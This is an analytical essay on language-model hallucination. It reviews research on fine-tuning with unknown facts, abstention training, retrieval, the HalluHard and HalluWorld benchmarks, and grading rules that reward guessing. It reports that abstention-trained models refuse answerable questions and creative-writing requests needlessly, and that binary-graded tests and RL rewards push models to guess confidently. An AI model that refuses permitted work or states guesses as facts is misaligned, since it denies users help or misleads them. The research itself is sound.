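A hospital that trains a model on patient records doesn't want the model to reveal a patient's diagnosis. The hospital may use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2 with invented facts. Without the noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At a moderate privacy setting, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at stricter settings the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency.

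Models trained this way make false claims as well as leaving out facts they failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on Wikipedia articles about AI and had it write articles on the same topics. About 38% of its claims were correct without privacy protection, and 32% with the stricter of two privacy settings. The developer can't solve this by repeating the private facts, because the method is meant to keep any one record from shaping the model.

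Training data also cannot cover events that happen after it is collected. Ramesh and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, to write articles on AI topics, most of which did not exist until after it was trained. It wrote them anyway, and about 28% of its claims were correct. Retraining on newer text would fill those gaps, but the model would still lack information about anything that happened after that text was collected.

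Learning about some people also doesn't stop a model from guessing about others. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the models began to make confident false predictions about people they had never read about at the same time as they began to learn about the people in their training text. They were less confident about the unfamiliar people, but still overconfident.

Finally, some questions have no answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) separates these from obscure questions because the two kinds call for different honest replies. The title of Kalai's dissertation is obscure, but a developer could repeat it in the training data until the model learned it. If a user asks for the title of a dissertation by someone who never wrote one, there is no title to repeat, and no developer could add a note about every work that doesn't exist.

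## Choosing the examples used in fine-tuning

Repeating facts in pretraining cannot cover every question a user might ask, so developers also need a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Fine-tuning examples can teach it to abstain, but they can also teach it to guess, even if every example is true.

Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs the question "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" with the correct answer, Miami. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it has learned. If it didn't, nothing in its weights connects the name with the city, and the easiest way for training to make "Miami" more probable is to teach the model to answer such questions with the name of an American city. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) put this question to a model they had fine-tuned only on correct answers, and it replied "New York".

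Leo Gao made the general argument in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that a model imitating people who know more than it does has to fill the gaps in its knowledge with guesses. It learns to state those guesses as confidently as the people stated their facts. Gao adds that nothing in the model's answer shows that it guessed.

### Sorting facts by what a model knows

To test the idea, researchers must find out which facts a model already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, with questions about places, people and organisations. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with a different random set of four solved examples. From each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per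 question.

| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right in all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right in some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size, varied the share of unknown facts from 0% to 100%, and tested the resulting models on other questions. The models always answered, so any drop in accuracy meant more false answers.

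The length of training made a large difference. After five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and deleting the unknown ones barely changed its accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all. With a half-and-half mixture, accuracy fell from an early peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. When a model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and the share of test questions in the highly known category that it answered correctly fell from 96% to 56%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

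The fine-tuning set should include more than the best-known facts. Training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" ones, because the model became better at producing answers it had previously given only some of the time.

### Two explanations of the harm

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns a "blind guess" from unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. It can't easily learn the answer to each one, but it can learn the overall distribution of those answers, and it falls back on that when a question is unfamiliar. They tested this on Llama 2 with multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the answer to every unfamiliar example was B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to an even split between B and C, although it still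 favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

They also trained three models on trivia. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar example, and it abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned regardless of what it knew, and its abstentions didn't track how unfamiliar a question was. This is evidence against the conjecture that developers need only delete errors and add examples of "I don't know", because those examples have to be attached to questions unfamiliar to the model.

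*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PaLM experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When the training set had equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the smallest Qwen model reached 93% on known facts outside the set, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, it ended at 96%.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Teaching the model that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece damaged what it had learned about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues therefore doubt that the model is learning a habit of guessing, which should form whatever the new facts are about. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced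 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Both explanations can be right, because they concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Interference explains why the model forgets those answers, but not how a model responds to a question it could never answer, such as one about the title of Kalai's dissertation. Kang's experiments study questions of that second kind.

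The interference explanation also suggests a remedy that doesn't change the examples. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for drifting from the copy's word probabilities as it trained on the full set. This reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the same method reduced forgetting from 7.4 points to 1.7. Although bad examples caused the forgetting, changing the training method prevented most of it. *PRISM* (2026) also changes the training method, by adjusting training on the words that carry facts, whereas an earlier method, NOVA, filters out examples unfamiliar to the model.

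### Building examples of "I don't know"

Filtering out unknown facts leaves a model with no examples of abstaining. To supply them, a developer samples several answers to each question from the model and checks them against the correct one. The developer keeps the correct answer in the training set for questions the model answers reliably, replaces it with "I don't know" for the rest, and then fine-tunes the model on both kinds of example.

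Meta used a version of this for Llama 3, under the principle that post-training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta took a snippet of pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it, then answer the question several times. Llama 3 graded the answers for agreement with the snippet and for how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal for the training set.

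Meta's procedure checks answers against a snippet of the training text, so a model that repeats a myth from the snippet would pass. Meta acknowledges that pretraining text is sometimes wrong, and it added a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common. Its description of the procedure gives no figures for the effect.

Zhang and colleagues do give figures for a cruder method, R-Tuning. They sorted questions into certain and uncertain sets by comparing a single answer from the base model with the correct one. In one version, the training text keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In another, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to each uncertain question.

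They also tried sorting without the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and if p(a) is the share of replies that give answer a, its uncertainty is

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero, and an even split between two answers gives ln 2, or about 0.69. The more uncertain half of the questions gets the label "I am unsure". This method takes little work, but it can't distinguish knowledge from a misconception that the model repeats every time.

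Both teams report accuracy on the questions that a model answered, which doesn't show how many correct answers were lost when it declined to answer. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, report that accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.8% after they relabelled unknown facts as "I don't know", but the model then answered only 58.7% of the questions. The table converts their result, and those for the version of R-Tuning that replaces answers, into shares of all questions. ParaRel is a set of factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

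| Model and test | Right: ordinary → with abstention examples | Wrong: ordinary → with abstention examples | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, factual questions | 43% → 36% | 57% → 22% | 41% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, topics in the training set | 67% → 38% | 33% → 6% | 56% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new topics | 42% → 23% | 58% → 7% | 70% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 33% → 4% | 67% → 5% | 90% |

Wrong answers fell a great deal in every row, and correct answers did too in most rows. LLaMA-13B attempted only 44 of every 100 questions on the ParaRel topics it had trained on, while the ordinary version of the model answered 67 correctly. It must therefore have declined at least 22 questions that the ordinary version got right.

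The sorting rule probably explains much of this. LLaMA-13B got only 42% of these questions right before fine-tuning, and one wrong answer was enough to mark a question as uncertain, so most of the training questions would have ended up in the uncertain set. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 67%. Some of that gain may come from learning which answers are common, but some of the "unknown" facts were probably already in the weights. PaLM 2-S lost far fewer right answers under a rule that counted a fact as unknown only if all 170 attempts failed, though the models and questions also differed.

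R-Tuning looks better on questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B refused 99% of the questions in one such set, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that declines more than half of ordinary questions would do fairly well on that test anyway.

### A test on newer models

Long answers are harder to label, because one paragraph can mix facts the model has with facts it lacks. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Recall Rewrite, a method that edits such answers claim by claim. GPT-5 mini splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about every factual one. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a correct answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the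 unknown claims, or as a refusal if too little is left.

The team fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on about 3,500 conversations and asked it for 500 biographies. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the percentages the team reports.

| Fine-tuning data | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
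| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

The middle row is the most favorable result here for the data view. An older filter, which drops any claim to which the base model assigns a low probability, removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed far more unsupported claims, but it also removed half the true ones. Its refusals in this test were almost all about people on whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. Simply replacing the human-written answers with the base model's own didn't help, since the model's answers also contain errors.

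In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of the answers' factual claims that were known.

| Known claims in training answers | Biography claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The 302 refusals taught the model to refuse, but only when the other examples stayed within what it knew, which fits Kang's trivia result. A half-cleaned set was hardly better than one with no known claims. The answers differed somewhat in length, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

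Needless refusals remained a problem. On a test that pairs real questions with versions containing invented nouns, Recall Rewrite raised refusals of the unanswerable versions from 51% to 79%, but it also raised refusals of the answerable ones from about 24% to 47%, though a model this small may not have known some of the answers. The model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which carried little risk of factual error.

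Alibaba's own fully trained version of Qwen 3 4B refused about as many biographies, 243, yet made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Alibaba's version had far more data and further stages of training. But it does suggest that a model of this size can refuse that often without losing so many true statements.

### Is this a data remedy?

Choosing fine-tuning examples counts as data choice under the definition used so far, because developers change only the training text, and false answers fall sharply. Someone who holds that bad data causes hallucination can point out that the model learned to guess from a badly chosen example and learned to stop from a well-chosen one. This supports the weak version of the data claim.

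The alignment reading starts from the fact that the right examples differ from model to model. Willenborg was born in Miami, but the best training answer is "Miami" for a model that has the fact and "I don't know" for one that lacks it. Developers have to test each new model to find out which answer to use, because checking that the example is true doesn't show what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to sort their questions for PaLM 2-S alone.

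Abstention examples also add no facts. They can help with new questions only if the model already has an internal signal that distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and training links that signal to what the model says. Supporters of alignment want models to report their own state accurately, and here the examples are only a means to that goal.

I'd call choosing fine-tuning examples alignment carried out through data. More importantly, it rules out treating quality as a property of the text that someone can establish once and supply to every model, as Musk does with his corrected corpus and Hain with verified facts. In fine-tuning, a perfectly accurate set of examples can make a model less accurate. The results also don't support the claim that better data alone can stop hallucination, since PaLM 2-S still answered 22% of questions wrongly and lost some correct answers.

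Becker and colleagues have released the data they rewrote for Qwen and for OLMo 3 7B, an open model from another developer. Training each model on the set made for the other would directly test how much it matters that the data match a particular model. If the gains remained, a data company could sell one set of examples for many models. The test would have to include obscure facts, because two models trained on much of the same web text will mostly give the same answers about famous ones.

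## Supplying documents when the model answers

A model that has learned to abstain when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation avoids a false answer but doesn't help anyone who needs the title. Retrieval can supply the title by letting the model read it in a document instead of recalling it.

### From question to citation

Retrieval begins with a query, which the model often writes. A vague query can fetch documents about the wrong subject. For example, a search for "Bill Adair" may return pages about the baseball manager instead of the journalist, two men whom Grokipedia merged.

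The search then runs on the web or in a chosen collection, and it may miss the right page. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford and the company Together AI gave six models web-search tools and asked them about the news. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, the models were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

Next comes selection. The system usually cuts long documents into passages and keeps the few that look most relevant. A common method turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

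similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The result is close to 1 when two texts have similar subjects. It doesn't measure whether they are true, so a page with a wrong title for Kalai's thesis scores about as well as a page with the right one.

The model then writes an answer from the selected passages, and it can misread them. *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (Wood and Forbes, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a list of facts about calcium, was asked to extract the facts about magnesium, and reported calcium's properties as magnesium's.

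Finally, the model cites its sources. It may garble a reference, or attach a real page that doesn't contain the claim.

These risks add up. If each of the five steps worked 97% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 86% of the time.

### Data choice or a different system

A hospital that approves in advance the guidelines its chatbot consults when answering is plainly choosing data. Web search fits that description less well, because nobody has vetted the web and a program picks new pages for every question. A developer who replaces the search engine, the ranking method or the model will get different answers from the same web, so some people regard retrieval as a different system rather than better data. In practice it is a mixture of both, and how much of it counts as data choice depends on how much a person selects in advance.

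Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, a Google Search feature that writes answers to queries. The court treated the output as Google's own statement, not as a displayed search result.

### Short questions with findable answers

Retrieval works very well on SimpleQA, the single-fact test on which Meta's Wikipedia-trained WikiExpert scored 23.5%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% right. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

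The comparison with WikiExpert isn't controlled, because GPT-5 is a much stronger model. But a Meta model with 405 billion parameters scored only 17.1% without search, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if GPT-5-thinking never abstained, at most one answer in twenty was wrong. For questions of this kind, looking up the fact works better than every attempt described so far to train it into the weights.

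Longer answers can also be accurate if the subject is familiar. In a chart from OpenAI, five of its models with browsing enabled have hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on three tests of long factual answers. Search may explain only part of this result, because Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models reach rates as low as about 1% on one of these tests, LongFact, without browsing. They think such tests have become too easy, since their topics are well documented online.

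### Invented court cases and legal research tools

Lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases no court decided, even though anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. That ease of checking should make legal research well suited to retrieval. AIMultiple reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin had recorded 1,598 cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by 9 June 2026 and was growing by about eight a day. Voss gives the same total but describes the cases as American, and says the total was roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

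The problem also occurs outside courts. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government review that contained made-up academic citations and an invented quotation.

These counts don't show how often AI gets the law wrong, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with its help. They also don't record which tools the lawyers used. A chatbot that answers from its weights can invent a case name as easily as a thesis title, and a search for the case would expose the error.

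Legal publishers sell tools that search for documents before answering, and some have marketed them as avoiding hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested these claims by putting legal questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

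Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support what it said. A tool can therefore hallucinate by this definition even if its publisher can guarantee that every link in an answer leads to a real case.

The tools may have improved since then, but the closest thing to a later check tested different products. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the same study and put them to newer general-purpose chatbots. Even with web search, about a third of the claims in the chatbots' answers failed. The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers rather than individual claims, but they suggest that the questions remain hard.

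### How HalluHard checks an answer

Those legal questions come from HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues built because models with search had nearly mastered older tests. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers posted up to 2023. Half of these papers are obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half are well known (more than 1,000). The medical questions come from published guidelines.

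Each question opens a conversation. A second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up after each of the model's first two replies, so the model replies three times. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In the first three fields, an automatic judge splits the reply into individual claims, each with its reference. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence. It opens the full text of promising sources, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the cited source exists and matches the reference, and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

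An older judge, SAFE, reads only search-engine snippets, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. Fan and colleagues compared both judges with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims from research answers. Their judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the decisions about content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other about content 92.5% of the time. Because their judge disagreed with the students' consensus on the content of about one claim in eight, it can show large differences but not differences of a few points.

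The judge checks coding replies differently because programmers seldom cite sources. It reads the whole reply and looks for software packages that don't exist, imports of missing functions, and calls with invented arguments. If it finds even one such error, it counts the whole reply as a hallucination.

### What search changed

Fan and colleagues ran each model on 100 of the opening questions in law, research and medicine, and on all 200 in coding, to save money. They checked up to five claims per reply. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had web search in the comparison. There are no results for Google's Gemini models with web search because the judge could not open the links they returned. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

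| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, mostly through large reductions in research and medicine. The rate rose in two cases, for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Claude in coding, but both increases are small enough to be chance, given about 1,500 claims in law and 600 replies in coding. These two results show no clear benefit from search, but they are not strong evidence that it did harm.

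In law, giving the model more time to reason may matter more than giving it documents. Without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of legal claims with reasoning switched off and on 25.7% at the highest setting. But it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one (33.5% against 28.8%), and Claude's results hardly changed with more reasoning, so this isn't a dependable remedy either.

The averages look alarming next to SimpleQA partly because they are shares of claims, not of questions, and a true claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it. A model without search must also produce its references from memory, which is a severe test of recall. The 60% for Claude therefore doesn't mean that three in five of its statements were false. HalluHard measures hallucination in the support sense, on questions that its designers chose for their difficulty.

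In the fields that required citations, errors increased as conversations grew longer. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, because the model's input includes its earlier answers, so its mistakes in effect become supplied documents. In coding, later replies had fewer errors, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

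### Wrong sources and misreported ones

A model can cite a source that doesn't exist, or cite a real one and misreport its contents. Fan and colleagues give an example of misreporting, in which a model writes that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced the test. The reference is correct, but according to the paper, the test's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checks that the paper exists will miss the error.

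For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted the failures separately. A claim can fail both checks.

| | Reference wrong | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed around four fifths of the bad references in both models. It did much less to correct what GPT-5.2-thinking said the sources contain. Subtracting one column from the other shows that, even with search, at least 45% of that model's claims and at least 22% of Claude's cited a real source that didn't support them.

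This resembles the decisive case described earlier, in which a model retrieves the right document and still answers incorrectly, but here the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may have seen an abstract and filled in the rest, while the judge read the whole paper. Some of these failures therefore come from the search step, and a tool that opens PDFs might prevent them.

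The gap between the two models may have a similar cause. Claude cited more encyclopaedia pages, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, which are harder to open and to report accurately. Both could search the same web, so the difference came from how each system used it.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Models tended to abstain when asked about invented papers and artworks, but guessed more often about real papers with fewer than 50 citations and real works by little-known artists. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, attributes this to faint traces in the training text, which lead the model to treat such questions as answerable and fill in the most likely details. A search is also most likely to find nothing on these obscure subjects, and whether the model then guesses depends largely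 on how its developers scored guesses in training.

### When the facts are already in the prompt

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) put facts directly into the prompt to test whether models misuse documents they have definitely received. The facts describe small worlds whose every detail a program can check. They apply the three-part definition discussed at the start.

Their most realistic test uses logs of an AI agent working on software tasks. The model receives 30,000 to 60,000 characters of commands and output, then answers a question about them. Some questions require reading off a value, finding the latest of several values, or identifying what caused a result. Others can't be answered from the log, and the right answer is "cannot determine". The table shows the share of wrong answers.

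| Question type | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | 0.9% | 9.5% | 35.2% |
| Tracking changes | 2.8% | 10.2% | 34.3% |
| Finding a cause | 0.9% | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| Cannot determine | 23.1% | 39.4% | 47.1% |
| All questions, including combined types | 5.9% | 15.7% | 38.4% |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread a fact in the text it was given, but it gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of the questions that had no definite answer. More documents can't fix that error, because the right response is to recognize that the documents are not enough.

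The questions were deliberately difficult. Liu and colleagues also cut the middle out of very long logs, which may have removed the evidence needed to answer a few questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude could reason at length, while GPT-4o was limited to 256 tokens, so the table exaggerates the gap between GPT-4o and the other two.

In a second test, which used a grid of rooms and objects, the strongest models again read the scene well but had trouble predicting what would happen next. GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of the reading questions wrong, and 25.3% of the questions about cause and effect, such as how a fire would spread. Fan and colleagues would not call most of the cause-and-effect errors hallucinations, since they classify faulty reasoning as a separate problem. The distinction matters to developers because a better search engine won't fix faulty reasoning.

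The grid also contained signs and notice boards, some of them misleading, which resemble retrieved documents. Models were supposed to rely on their own observations over the signs, but even strong models partly followed a sign that contradicted those observations. In one set of levels, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42.0% of the questions wrongly with an *accurate* notice board and 28.4% without it. Liu and colleagues suspect that written rules disrupted reasoning the model would otherwise have done correctly. This result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, but it clearly shows that true, relevant text can produce more false answers.

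False text also raised error rates somewhat when it appeared alongside correct information. Liu and colleagues asked questions about chess positions, once with no written description and once with a one-line description in which they had swapped two pieces. Most of the questions also came with a correct diagram of the board. With the faulty description, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, and that of OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.0% to 6.0%.

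### The claim of 100% elimination

If the way documents present facts leads models into errors, a possible fix is to rewrite the documents before the model reads them. Wood and Forbes, of the company Acurai, claim that this removes hallucination completely. They theorize that models hallucinate when they confuse two similar noun phrases with different meanings, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with calcium and magnesium.

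Their system splits a question about the chemical and physical properties of both elements into four questions. It rewrites the passages as short, self-contained statements, and sends the statements about calcium only with the questions about calcium. It also replaces each citation or part number with a placeholder and restores the original afterwards, so the model never has to copy it. This is a sensible precaution against garbled references, but the model can still attach a genuine reference to the wrong claim.

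Wood and Forbes tested the system on RAGTruth, a public collection of questions, passages and model answers. They reran 37 cases in which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had contradicted the passages, this time with rewritten inputs. All 37 new answers agreed with the passages.

All 37 cases succeeded, but Wood and Forbes calculate that the true success rate could be as low as 91%. They also graded the answers themselves, though they published them for others to check. Every case had already gone wrong once, so rerunning the original prompts might have fixed some by chance, but Wood and Forbes report no such comparison. They did not test cases that the models had originally answered correctly, where rewriting might introduce errors.

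Their worked example shows how that could happen. The original passage describes calcium as a conductor of electricity, but a poor one compared with most other metals. The rewritten version describes it only as a conductor. An answer based on the rewritten version would not contradict the original, but it would mislead a reader choosing a metal for a wire.

The theory doesn't cover every error either. The model that described SimpleQA as time-sensitive contradicted the paper, but it had not obviously confused two similar names.

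Wood and Forbes report that each question came with just three passages, nearly all of them relevant, and they limit the result to systems that send the model only factual text. Many systems send hundreds of passages, including irrelevant ones. The method therefore helps only after a search has found the right documents and discarded the rest. Its success is measured by fidelity to those documents, so if a passage contains a myth, the model has to repeat it to get a perfect score.

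## Tests and rewards that favour guessing

When a search finds nothing useful, a model still has to guess or abstain. Post-training is partly meant to remove false answers, but many survive it. In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to the way developers grade their models.

Most tests of language models use binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average. On a question with a finite list of possible answers, one of them correct, the best guess always has some chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however little the model knows. A random date for Kalai's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. The same argument applies to a model with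 a search engine.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in June 2025, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repair, and found that nine used binary grading. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4 and a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

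The team chose these tests for their influence, so nine in ten is not an estimate for all tests. Five of the ten came from HELM, a large collection that also includes questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer. One question describes two people running from the scene of a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb.

Tests can affect hallucination even though they don't change a model's weights, because developers use test scores to choose their data, their training methods and the version they release. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the conflict in their 2026 paper by testing two small OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that abstaining would earn no credit and that they should always make their best guess.

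| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the scoring was left out, o4-mini would top a leaderboard based on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers as GPT-5-mini. Once both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Guessing raised its accuracy by 5.8 points but added almost ten false answers for each extra correct one, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

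The training text and weights were the same in the first two rows, yet one instruction more than tripled the false answers. Bad training text cannot account for that difference.

The table gives less support to the idea that leaderboards force developers to build models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini, which shows that a developer can resist whatever pressure leaderboards may create.

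### A penalty tied to confidence

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from giving it. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

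L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The 2026 version has the correct figure.

On a test of 100 questions, a model might be 95% confident in each of its answers to 60 questions and 20% confident in each of the other 40. If its confidence is accurate, it will get, on average, 57 right answers from the first group and 8 from the second.

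| | Right | Wrong | Binary grading | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 65 | 35 | 65 | −40 |
| Abstains on the 40 | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

Under binary grading, the strategy with 35 false answers scores higher than the one with 3. Deducting 3 points for each false answer reverses the order by a wide margin. In this example, any penalty above 0.25 points would reverse it, because an answer with a 20% chance of being right breaks even at a penalty of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

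Examiners have long used such penalties, including in India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer does no harm to its score and abstain when the penalty is high. They want the main tests to adopt this rule, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence when many others reward guessing.

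They tested the idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a safeguard in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When the question did not mention the scoring, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty the team tried, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because there the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

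The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. A scoring rule can make it worthwhile to abstain below 75% confidence, but it helps only if the model can tell roughly how likely it is to be right.

### Hallucination in reasoning models

In reinforcement learning, the grading rule becomes part of the training. Developers have used this kind of training to build reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The usual reward is one point for an answer that matches the key and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so training pushes the model to guess when it is unsure.

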